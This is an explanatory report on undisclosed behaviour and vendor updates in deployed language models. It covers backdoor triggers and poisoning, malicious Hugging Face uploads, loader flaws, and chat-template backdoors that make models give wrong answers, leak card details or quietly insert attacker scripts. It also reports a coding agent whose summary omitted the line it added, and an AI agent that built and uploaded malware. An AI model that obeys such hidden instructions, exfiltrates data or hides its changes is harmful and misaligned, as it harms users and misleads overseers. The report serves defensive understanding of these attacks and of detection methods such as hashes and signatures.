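# Hidden Functions and Vendor Updates in Deployed AI Model Weights

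## Model weights, the software that runs them, and who can change them

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Models differ from one another almost entirely in their weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how a model turns input into output. Few organisations train their own models. Most use one trained by a company such as OpenAI, Alibaba or Mistral, and a growing number run it on their own machines. This raises two security questions: whether the weights contain behaviour that the maker has not disclosed, and whether the maker can change the model after delivering it.

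Buyers of ordinary software face similar questions, but an auditor who has the source code can at least read it. Model weights contain no comparable text. They are set by a training procedure rather than a programmer, through a vast number of small adjustments that fit the model's output to its training examples. A rule such as "refuse this subject" usually has no single place among the numbers where an auditor could find it.

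### One prompt through a locally run model

Suppose a law firm downloads Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released in August 2026 as an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download and run. The "27B" stands for roughly 27 billion weights, which fill about 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. Many users shrink the file by quantisation, which stores each weight at lower numerical precision. At four bits per weight, the model takes about 13.5 gigabytes and fits on a good consumer graphics card. The firm now has a checkpoint, which is one saved and fixed version of the weights. Alibaba can publish other checkpoints under similar names, and a quantised copy is strictly a different set of numbers from the one Alibaba trained.

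Weights on a disk do nothing until a program called the runtime loads them. (Some model file formats can also carry program code, which is a separate danger.) The runtime also feeds the weights input and acts on their output. When an employee types "The contract ends on the last day of", the runtime often puts a system prompt, which the employee may never see, in front of those words. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) terminology for attacks on AI, defines a system prompt as application-specific instructions from the model's developer or the application's designer.

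Next the runtime cuts the whole text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up the number of each in a fixed vocabulary. It passes these through layer after layer of multiplication and addition with the weights. Out comes one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the runtime turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

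where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T, the "temperature", is a setting in the runtime. Take a vocabulary of only three tokens, "May", "June" and "the", with scores of 5, 3 and 1. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. At T = 0.5 "May" rises to about 98%. The weights are identical in both cases, so a change of one setting has changed how the model behaves.

The runtime then picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one, until it picks a marker that ends the answer. This process doesn't change the weights, and the model keeps no memory of the conversation unless the runtime saves the text and feeds it in again later.

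So far the result is only text on a screen. But the runtime, or other software around it, may treat some of that text as a command to open a file, run a program or fetch a web page. Engineers call the surrounding software a harness, which turns a chatbot into an agent. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge computer scientist whom Hall interviewed for *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, places much of the danger there. Weights cannot open a network connection themselves, but they can produce text that leads a harness to open one if it has permission. The harm that a hidden behaviour can cause therefore depends heavily on the permissions the customer sets.

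### Five arrangements

In a hosted service, such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek's app, the weights stay on the operator's servers and the customer sends prompts over the internet. The operator can swap the model between one prompt and the next. Companies other than the developer can host an open-weight model. Albergotti (2025) reported in *DeepSeek’s hidden security risks foreshadow AI’s future* that cloud companies began offering DeepSeek's R1 model within days of its release. Their customers use DeepSeek's weights without sending any data to DeepSeek.

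A company can also buy access to a closed model, one whose maker does not publish the weights, inside the cloud environment where it already keeps its data. The cloud provider usually runs the model under an agreement with the maker. Prompts stay within that environment, and the company can often choose among versions until the maker retires them, but it cannot access the weights.

Armed forces, intelligence services and some banks go further and install a closed model on a network with no internet connection. New weights arrive only if somebody transfers them in. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon brought before the courts the question of how much control a maker keeps in practice over a model it has handed to a government.

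Many people run a model that came with their phone, browser or operating system, not one they chose. Google, for instance, has shipped a small model called Gemini Nano with Chrome. The weights are stored on the user's device, but the vendor can replace them through ordinary software updates, often without prompting the user.

Once a customer has downloaded open weights, the copy on its disk stays the same even if the maker publishes a new checkpoint or withdraws the old one from its website. The exception is when the customer has configured its software to fetch the newest version automatically.

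The table gives the usual case for each arrangement; contracts and configurations vary.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can replace them | Who sees the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | The maker or another hosting company | The operator of the service, at any time | The operator |
| Closed model in the customer's cloud | The cloud provider, on the maker's terms | The maker and the cloud provider; the customer can often delay | The customer; the cloud provider has technical access; the maker only if the terms allow it |
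| Closed model on an isolated network | The customer or its contractor, usually without the right to inspect them | Whoever may bring files onto the network, using a version from the maker | The customer and any contractor working on that network |
| Model bundled into a phone, browser or operating system | The user's device | The vendor, through software updates | Software on the device; the vendor too if that software sends prompts to its servers |
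| Downloaded open weights | The customer | The customer | The customer, unless the runtime or a connected tool sends them elsewhere |

Some products combine these arrangements. Thomson Reuters moved document-review work from Anthropic's Claude to its own model, Thomson-1, which it built on an adaptation of Alibaba's Qwen, according to *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026). The legal software firm Harvey trained its Tenet model on top of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A law firm that subscribes to Harvey uses a hosted service, and Harvey decides when the model changes. Tenet's weights may still contain whatever Moonshot's training left in them.

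### What arrived and what can change

Disconnecting a machine from the internet largely determines who can change the model, but it does not remove behaviour that training put into the weights before delivery. That behaviour is present in every copy and works just as well offline.

A customer can test a hosted service thoroughly on Monday and get answers from a different model on Tuesday. A test result holds for one checkpoint, run by one version of the runtime with one system prompt and one group of settings, and changing any of these can make the result out of date. Each of them has an update channel, which is any route by which new weights, settings or software reach a deployed model. A customer who closes these channels also keeps every flaw that the maker later finds and fixes.

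A vendor update and a hidden function can look the same to a customer. For example, a model might start giving worse answers on January 1. The vendor may have replaced the weights overnight. Or the weights may be unchanged, but the runtime writes the current date into every prompt, and training had tied worse answers to dates in the new year. A customer who holds the weight file can tell these cases apart by comparing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes, from before and after January 1. If the hashes match, the weights are the same. Customers of a hosted service can't make this check because they don't have the file.

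### Planted, undisclosed and accidental behaviour

A coding assistant might write less secure programs whenever a prompt mentions a certain charity. This behavior could arise in several quite different ways.

The behaviour may be a backdoor, meaning that someone deliberately planted it in the model to appear only under a condition they chose. The input or circumstance that switches a backdoor on, here the charity's name, is called the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues use a well-known kind of example from image recognition, in which a small square of white pixels makes a model give the label the attacker wants. In their glossary, they also list the term "trojan" for such a modification and add that the trigger must be rare in normal operation, or ordinary use would reveal the backdoor. Someone other than the model's maker can plant a backdoor by controlling part of the training data (data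 poisoning) or by gaining control over the weights themselves (model poisoning), for instance by altering a copy before passing it on.

The maker may instead have a policy on the subject that it hasn't disclosed to customers. Censorship of political topics in Chinese models is the usual example. Such a policy usually applies without a secret signal, so anyone who raises the subject will encounter it. American makers also train their models to refuse some requests. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, investigated a break-in by an experimental OpenAI model. Hall recounts that the commercial American models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and it turned to a Chinese open-weight model. Whether such a refusal counts as undisclosed depends on what the maker told customers in its documents, and the same test applies to Chinese and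 American makers.

The behaviour may also have arisen by accident. If the charity's name often appeared near amateur code in the training text, the model may have learned to associate the two. The maker may then know as little about the behaviour as the customer does.

A model may also write insecure code because of a fault in the software that runs it, not in its weights. If the runtime cuts long prompts short and drops the instruction to write secure code, that is an ordinary software flaw, which a patch to the runtime would fix but new weights would not. Vassilev and colleagues exclude from their taxonomy design and implementation flaws that cause failures without an attacker.

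Undisclosed functionality is behaviour in a delivered model that its maker has not told the user about. It includes backdoors, unannounced policies and accidental biases. All three do the same damage to the customer who ships the insecure program, but the remedy and the blame differ. Repeated tests can show that the code gets worse when the charity's name appears, but not, by themselves, that anybody intended it. An accusation of planting needs further evidence, such as training records, testimony, or a trigger so arbitrary that it is unlikely to have arisen by chance.

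How much an investigator can learn also depends on access. In a black-box test, the investigator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. In a white-box test, they can also read the weights and the internal activity, which is the intermediate numbers the model computes on its way to an answer. The terms come from computer security, and NIST applies them to attackers. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* describes white-box attackers as having full knowledge of the system and black-box attackers as having limited access. Customers of a hosted service can run only black-box tests, while anyone who has downloaded the weights can run both kinds.

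Even then, much of the evidence is missing, because "open" releases seldom include the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. There are exceptions, including a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together. For most models, though, an outsider can study the weights but cannot check what produced them.

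### Why the matter became pressing

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and its app topped Apple's download chart. Most of the alarm concerned the app, which collects a great deal of user data and sends it to China. Albergotti drew attention to the weights as a separate, less understood issue. Alex Stamos, then chief information security officer of the security firm SentinelOne, considered the risk from the weights mostly theoretical because the model could only output text at that point. He expected the risk to grow once people could download models that read the screen and fetch things from the web. Researchers had already planted backdoors in language models in the laboratory, although Albergotti doubted this was possible and saw no evidence of backdoors in R1's weights.

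Since then agents have become ordinary products, and many businesses have adopted Chinese open-weight models, though it is hard to say how many. Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of competing models. According to Quartz (2026), Chinese models received 4.5% of US companies' tokens there in the first half of 2025 and more than 30% in every week from early February 2026, with a peak of 46%. Later in July, eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* gave a higher figure in its title. By August, Mozilla counted seven Chinese open-weight models among the ten most used on the marketplace.

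However, OpenRouter's users shop around among models, and cheap models attract bulk work, so its figures probably overstate how widely those models are used. Data from the payments company Ramp, which Nolan cites, show much lower use. In July 2026 only 6.1% of its customers that spent money on AI paid for platforms serving open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January, while Anthropic and OpenAI each had around 40%. Spending figures understate use, because a company that downloads weights may pay their maker nothing. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Both companies told a congressional inquiry that they had not paid a Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

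Neither measure tracks a model after someone adapts and renames it. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's autumn survey, reports more than 170,000 models derived from Qwen alone.

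## Whether a model file can run code or contact its maker

Model weights alone cannot "phone home", as people who run open-weight models often say in response to worries about spying. To send data, a program must have the operating system open a connection to some address, and an array of numbers cannot do this by itself. Even a complete virus stored among the weights would do nothing until another program extracted and ran it.

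People usually download a whole folder, though, not just the weights. A typical Hugging Face repository also holds a configuration file that describes the model's structure, a tokenizer file, a chat template and sometimes Python code from the uploader. A runtime from another supplier then reads all of these files. *Are Foreign Open Weight Models a Security Risk?*, an episode of the security consultants' podcast AI Security Ops, argues that the fear that local weights will contact their maker is usually misplaced. The hosts worry more about unsafe file formats, fake repositories and the tools around the model, and the cases on record support them.

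### Files that run code on loading

For years, researchers commonly saved models with pickle, Python's general-purpose format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and an instruction can call a function by name. An attacker can use this to make Python run system commands while it loads the file, before the user has typed a prompt. *Models Are Codes* (2024), a study of malicious code on model-sharing sites, compared 15 popular formats for this weakness. It also described attacks through the loading scripts that come with some datasets.

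Hugging Face scans uploaded pickle files against lists of allowed and forbidden operations. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) points out that such lists are bound to be incomplete. An attacker needs only one harmful function that the lists miss. A stricter loader is a better defence. Since version 2.6, PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, has by default refused pickle files that contain anything beyond weights and a few simple kinds of data.

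Safetensors, a newer format from Hugging Face, contains no instructions. The file opens with a header that lists each array's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest is raw numbers. This removes the pickle problem, but it doesn't make the other files in the folder safe or limit what the numbers can make the model do.

DeepSeek published R1's weights as safetensors, but the model's configuration still required users to switch on a setting called trust_remote_code. This setting allows Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, to run Python files from the repository with the user's own permissions. Martin, Stangl and colleagues (2025), who examined the release for the security firm HiddenLayer in January 2025, read those files and reported in *DeepSh*t* that they found nothing overtly malicious. They warned that DeepSeek could change the code at any moment and that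 the finding might not hold for derivatives. A search for "deepseek-r1" already returned more than a thousand models. Still, an expert can read a few Python files and reach a fairly firm conclusion about that version, which nobody can do with billions of weights.

Attackers have used the same setting. On November 24, 2026, an account published a fake Llama model whose files contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. Its configuration file directed Transformers to the attacker's Python code, and two pickle files carried the same payload in case the user loaded those instead. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the security firm JFrog, reports that an AI agent had built and uploaded the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the payload on its own machine and published its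 own secrets. Five hours later the account uploaded another fake, which contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no outside victim.

In a cruder case in May 2026, someone copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word into a repository with a similar name and added a script that fetched malware for Windows. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) identified the malicious code on May 7, when the repository was among the most popular on Hugging Face. It had over 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, the attackers had almost certainly inflated that number, which makes it nearly useless as a count of victims.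 Users also had to run the script themselves.

### Flaws in the loading software

In 2026 researchers found several ways for a downloaded model to run its own code even with trust_remote_code left off, which is supposed to prevent this.

Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes the most serious of these flaws. When Transformers read a model's configuration file, it copied every field into its internal settings without checking whether a stranger should be able to set it. One of these settings determined which software computed attention, the calculation by which a model relates the words in a prompt to each other. If the setting's value had the form "owner/name", Transformers treated it as a Hugging Face repository, downloaded the Python package there and ran it. By adding one line to a model's configuration file,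 an attacker could therefore take over the computer of anyone who loaded the model, even with trust_remote_code off.

The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2026-4372, entered Transformers on August 29, 2025, and Hugging Face removed it on March 4, 2026. Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in that time. But the attack worked only if the user had also installed the optional package kernels, which had about 1.7 million downloads over the same months. The smaller number is a better guide to exposure, though automated systems download the same package repeatedly, and neither number measures how many people loaded a malicious model. The official Spanish record, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), lists every version before the fix as affected, while Pluto Security lists only those from 4.56.0 onward. Nearly three months after the fix, people and machines were still downloading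 vulnerable versions seven to eight million times a week.

Another flaw in Transformers involved LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-45946 · Hugging Face · Huggingface/Transformers* (2026) records that the downloaded configuration file could override a user's choice to refuse remote code.

Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, report similar problems in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, which users install about 200,000 times a day. The library ran its safety check and loaded the code at separate points. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, describes two ways to exploit this gap. An attacker could change the configuration in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the check and the load. The attacker could also name a file "None.py". When the user had asked for no custom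 code, the library turned the empty setting into that filename, found the file and ran it. Hugging Face released a fix on May 1, almost three months before Zaban and Shani published.

Hugging Face's own servers were vulnerable to the same kind of attack. The July 2026 break-in began with a malicious dataset that exploited a template flaw and a loader for remote code, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*.

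All of these are faults in conventional code, which engineers can sometimes verify formally by writing a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property and having a computer check every step. Such a proof for a program that reads model files could rule out certain attacks that use malformed files. But a proof covers only a property that somebody has stated precisely, and nobody can state precisely everything that a model's weights have learned, so a backdoored model would still run without a fault on fully verified software.

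### Chat templates and tokenizers

A model trained for conversation takes its input in a fixed layout, with markers showing where each turn begins and ends. The chat template is a small program that produces this layout. It runs on every prompt and may contain conditions, so whoever edits it can add instructions that the user never sees.

This matters most for GGUF, a popular format that packs quantised weights, tokenizer and template into one file. Makers usually publish full-precision weights, and volunteers convert them to GGUF for everyone else. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. They then tested what a dishonest volunteer could do without touching the weights. If T is the original template, m the conversation, τ the trigger phrase and π the hidden instruction, the altered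 template T′ works as follows:

T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

When a prompt lacks the trigger phrase, the model receives the same text as it would from the clean template, so tests that never use the phrase cannot reveal the change.

The team tried this on 18 models from seven families, including Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Each model answered 500 factual questions with the clean template and with the altered one, each with and without the phrase "please answer precisely". When the phrase was present, the altered template added an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers, and average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. Neither the phrase alone nor the altered template alone made much difference. The wrong answers were also hard to spot. For example, one model said Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him to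 go into medicine, when the correct answer was the priesthood.

With a different trigger and instruction, models inserted a link chosen by the attacker in about 90% of answers, or 81% when the template included an instruction to hide it in text that browsers do not display. Results were nearly the same on four runtimes. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a close variant that can also place the hidden instruction directly before the user's message.

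Unlike many earlier template attacks, this one exploits no software flaw. In 2024, for example, developers patched a runtime called llama-cpp-python because a malicious template could run system commands through it. That patch does not stop this attack, because the altered template only adds text, which every template is allowed to do.

Hugging Face's security scans did not flag the altered models that Fogel and colleagues uploaded. A person could have found the change, because a template is readable text and the attack adds fewer than ten lines. The simplest check is to compare the template line by line with the one in the maker's own repository. But many organisations customise their templates for good reasons, so at scale this check would raise many false alarms. A scanner that looks for suspicious patterns would raise fewer, but an attacker can disguise the trigger, for instance by encoding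 it. The team reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, a popular desktop runtime, and neither had committed to a fix when the paper came out.

By November 2026, attackers were using altered templates against real users. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, downloaded 2,428 times in total.

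Three of the models targeted people who use coding agents. Whenever a message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download a script and run it. The other two contained a remote access trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of the computer. It was stored after the weights, in a part of the GGUF file that runtimes never read. The safetensors loader refuses any file with extra data like this. The account first published both models with clean templates. On November 26 it replaced these with templates that made the model open every answer with a command. If a user pasted the command into Windows PowerShell, it would extract and start the trojan.

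The number of victims is unknown, despite Düzgün's title, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) also explains that loading these files does nothing by itself. For the attack to work, the user must paste the command or have given an agent permission to run commands. The count of five models is a minimum, because an attacker can easily disguise a template.

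Attackers can also exploit the tokenizer file, which holds the model's vocabulary. If an attacker swaps the entries for "approve" and "reject", the software prints one wherever the model output the other. The account behind the fake Llama model also tested a tokenizer loader with nine malformed repositories, according to ThreatRoundup.

Third parties made all of these malicious uploads, publishing fakes or altered copies under names that borrowed from Llama, OpenAI or Qwen. The makers of the original models planted nothing in them. The cases are strong evidence that a download can be dangerous, but they provide very little evidence about whether Meta, OpenAI or Alibaba can be trusted.

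### What a quiet network shows

A user who suspects a local model of contacting its maker can record the machine's network traffic. In *Detecting Hidden Backdoors in Large Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis at the Swiss university FHNW, Peechat (2025) tested distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 this way. These are smaller Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, so the thesis did not test R1 itself. Peechat ran them on a local machine, captured network packets with the program Wireshark, listed open connections and repeated tests in a container without network access. The prompts included politically sensitive questions and known trigger phrases.

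Peechat observed no unauthorised communication. Some answers to political questions switched language unexpectedly, which Peechat did not consider a sign of malice. Peechat calls the results inconclusive because the study had a short observation period and tested few prompts and model variants.

Recording network traffic for longer would help with only part of the question. Weights alone cannot send anything, so with no tools attached, the traffic would have looked the same whether or not the weights contained a backdoor. The recording is therefore no evidence about a backdoor, however long it runs. It also would not reveal harm within the model's answers, such as insecure code or a false fact about Tesla's father.

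The recording does test the runtime and any code that came with the download. If it shows no traffic, that is reasonable evidence that they sent nothing during those hours, though it would miss code that waits for a certain date. Malicious traffic can also look normal. The fake Llama model sent the passwords and keys it collected to a repository on Hugging Face, where its users would have been downloading models anyway. Other traffic is harmless, such as the update checks that many desktop runtimes make when they start.

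### Tools as a route outward

A local model cannot contact its maker by itself, but it can once the runtime, or a harness around it, gives it tools. The harness describes the tools in the system prompt, carries out any request the model writes in the right format, such as a request to open a web page, and adds the result to the conversation.

Opening a web page can also send data, because the server's owner receives any extra text attached to the address. A model that can read files and open pages can copy a password from a file into an address and request the page. A shell tool, which lets the model run system commands, usually allows it to do both. Even an ordinary chat window can leak data if it loads images automatically, since the model only has to write an image address with the data attached.

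Fogel and colleagues demonstrated the whole sequence with Browser Use, an open-source agent that operates a web browser. They gave it a copy of Qwen3-14B with an altered template and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. The template's hidden instructions activated when "Card Number" and "CVV" appeared in the conversation, as they do at any normal checkout. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent began that step by running a line of code that sent the customer's name, email, address and full card details to the researchers' server. It then completed the purchase as usual. In three trials that never reached a checkout, it sent nothing.

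A recording of network traffic on the developer's machine would not have revealed the attack in their other demonstration. They altered the template of a coding model in OpenHands, a platform for software-writing agents, and used the phrase "make it production ready" as the trigger. In the triggered trials, the agent tidied up the project as asked, but it also added a line to the web page to load a script from the attacker's server. Its summary did not mention the line. The agent did not need to contact the attacker, because the connection came later, from the browser of anyone who opened the finished application.

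The hidden instruction came from a template in both cases, but a harness handles a tool request the same way whatever led the model to write it. Behaviour trained into the weights could therefore produce the same requests, as could an instruction on a malicious web page that the agent reads.

The success rate of hidden instructions varies widely between models. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, office and travel tasks, the hidden instruction in the altered template succeeded in 69% of triggered runs with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. In most of the runs where Qwen did not follow the instruction, it either concentrated on the user's task or ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning, so its low figure does not reflect caution.

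The benchmark's own defence marks off text from outside sources so that the model will not obey it, but this had no measurable effect because the template had put the instruction in the system prompt. On another benchmark, a defence that adds warnings to the prompt cut the attack's success rate with Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed every legitimate task.

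## How a vendor changes a deployed model and how a customer can tell

The malicious uploads on Hugging Face came from strangers. A model's maker or host can change the model's behavior more easily, by sending a new version through a channel the customer already trusts.

### Four routes for new weights

A customer of a hosted service sends a model name with every prompt, and the operator decides which weights that name stands for. To replace the model, an engineer loads new weights onto some of the servers, directs a small share of the traffic to them and, if nothing breaks, moves the rest over. The customer's software keeps sending the same name. On January 29, 2026, for example, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different and larger model. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne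 and colleagues (2026) detected the change from outside and confirmed it using Together AI's public changelog.

Vendors intend some model names to point to different versions over time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through such a name and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

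Many operators also offer dated versions. A customer can pin one, so that its software requests that version instead of the newest. But a pinned version lasts only as long as the operator keeps it running. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the test over 13 months with a total of 248,400 requests. The first round, in September 2025, included four models. A year later, the providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the access route Facchini used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but the extra money it gave to founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. In their documents, the providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes. In both cases Facchini could check, the provider gave less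 notice than it had promised.

In a customer's own cloud environment, a new version usually appears in a catalogue beside the old one. An administrator tries it on the company's tasks and switches the company's software to it before the old version's retirement date. On an isolated network, somebody carries in the package, and the customer's staff typically check it, run it on a test system and approve it before an administrator loads it in place of the old model. The maker cannot finish this process without the customer's staff, which matters in the dispute over Claude on military networks.

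Browser updates usually involve no such approval. According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025, revised November 2026), Chrome looks for a new version of Gemini Nano each time it starts. It keeps using the old weights while it downloads a complete new set in the background. It then switches without a restart, and the next request from a web page goes to the new model. Chrome also checks daily for new LoRA weights, small add-ons that adapt the model to one job such as proofreading. Two people with the same version of Chrome may have different models, because the browser chooses a larger or smaller variant to suit the hardware.

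A web page's code can't look up which version of the model it is using. When a developer asked about versions on a Chrome discussion list (Ellis, 2025), Thomas Steiner of the Chrome team replied that Google deliberately hides the version from scripts and that users won't know when an update has happened. Users can find the installed version on one of Chrome's internal pages. They can also turn the feature off in the browser's settings (Android Authority), and a company can disable it by policy, which deletes the model. Google's guide describes no way to keep an old version.

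Apple updates its built-in language model through operating system updates. According to Apple's *Foundation Models updates*, the model changes when a person installs iOS 26.4 and again with iOS 27, and developers should test their prompts each time. Someone who postpones the system update keeps the old model but usually goes without the update's other fixes. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* advises developers to record the old model's answers and compare them with the new one's. They need the record because Apple includes the older model only in its beta programme.

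An update can also make a customer's own work unusable. Some developers had trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that specialise Apple's model. Each adapter worked with only one version of the model, and Apple had warned that developers would need to retrain their adapters for system updates. In the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a developer asked for the tools to retrain one for iOS 27 and was told that Apple no longer supported adapters.

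Customers who run open weights can receive a new version without noticing. With Hugging Face's Transformers library, a program that names only a repository gets whatever is currently on its main branch. If the maker uploads new weights on Tuesday, a server that restarts on Wednesday with an internet connection will download and run them. The attacker who swapped clean GGUF templates for malicious ones in November 2026 could have reached existing users this way if their software fetched the newest files. To prevent unnoticed updates, a developer can specify a commit, which is a saved state of the repository, by its identifier in the line that loads the model. The identifier is computed from the repository's contents, so nobody can put different files under it. The developer can also download the files once and block the program from going online.

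### The same weights with different behaviour

A vendor can change a model's answers without changing its weights. On three occasions in 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok answered users of X under altered system prompts. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that two of the incidents were attributed to rogue employees and the other to a bad update.

Faults in the serving software can have a similar effect. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) note that bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An operator may also add a filter that replaces some answers with refusals, route easy prompts to a cheaper model, or quantise the weights and keep selling the result under the same name. Quantisation can affect more than quality, since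 researchers have built models with backdoors that appear only after the weights are quantised.

How often a model reasons before it answers can also change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a hosted model that reasoned first in 59% of runs in June. When the researchers later tried to recreate the June set-up under the same model name, the model reasoned first in every run. By August, one measure of bias had halved while a closely related one had stayed the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change.

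A customer who runs a model locally controls all of this but can change it by accident. A runtime update may change the default temperature or how it applies the chat template, so the customer has to pin the runtime and its settings as well as the weights.

### Hashes and signatures

A customer that has the model file on its own disk can detect any change to the weights by comparing hashes. For example, a toy model file might hold one weight, stored as the single character 2. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns this file into a 64-character string that begins d4735e3a. Changing the weight to 3 alters one bit of the file, and the string then begins 4e074085.

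If somebody slightly changes one of the 27 billion weights in a full-size model such as Qwen3.8-27B, the hash will also change completely, though users will probably never notice a difference in the model's answers. Two different files could in principle share a SHA-256 hash, but there are 2^256 possible hashes, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, and nobody has ever found such a pair.

A matching hash proves, for practical purposes, that two files are identical, but it is no evidence that either is safe. If the maker planted a backdoor before publishing the hash, every exact copy would contain the backdoor and still pass the check. A mismatch doesn't prove tampering either, because quantising the weights or saving them in another format also changes the hash.

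The customer also needs a trustworthy hash to compare with. An attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash printed next to it. A digital signature solves this problem, because only the holder of a secret key can make one and anybody can check it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a common format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the format in June 2025. According to OpenSSF, it works with models of any type and size and supports several kinds of keys and certificates.

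Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains how to sign and verify a model. The maker's software computes a hash of every file in the model's folder and lists each hash with its file's path in a manifest, which the maker signs. The customer's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature. With Sigstore, a signing service that many open-source projects use, the signer logs in with an existing account instead of keeping a key secret for years. The customer has to state whose signature to expect, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show, because otherwise a fake model with a stranger's valid signature would pass.

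The manifest covers the whole folder, so an altered chat template or tokenizer fails the check, as altered weights do. But a volunteer who converts a model to GGUF creates a new file, which the maker's signature does not cover. Adoption is also patchy. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and HiddenLayer, which helped write the specification, says Google's Kaggle is also adopting it.

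A valid signature shows who released the files and that nobody has changed them since. Google (2023) argued that signing would expose tampered models or let investigators trace them to whoever signed them, but acknowledged that a signature "cannot answer every question" about a model. The maker can sign a backdoored model, and the signature will still be valid. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's AI working group, explained in a podcast from OpenSSF (2026) that customers can't tell whether a model has a backdoor by looking at the weights either.

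File signatures also don't help customers of a hosted service, who receive only the model's text output and not its files. In an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif proposes that operators sign each answer and tie it to a model version, but notes that no production system does this. Until one does, customers have to infer model changes from the answers.

### Detecting changes from the answers alone

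*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Half the numbers were prime, so the June version did about as well as guessing. It had largely stopped reasoning step by step, although the prompt asked for this, and it called nearly every number composite. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2% between its March and June versions. OpenAI offered the March and June versions as separately dated releases, so the paper compared known versions and did not uncover a secret update.

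A model's answers also vary when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that a single version gave a different answer 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when asked again. A useful test has to separate a real change from this variation.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the comparison into a statistical test. A customer collects answers from the service and from a reference model, meaning a trusted or earlier version, and measures how similar they are. Two answers to the same prompt count as more similar the more positions they have with the same token. The test then computes

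D = S_RR + S_HH − 2 S_RH

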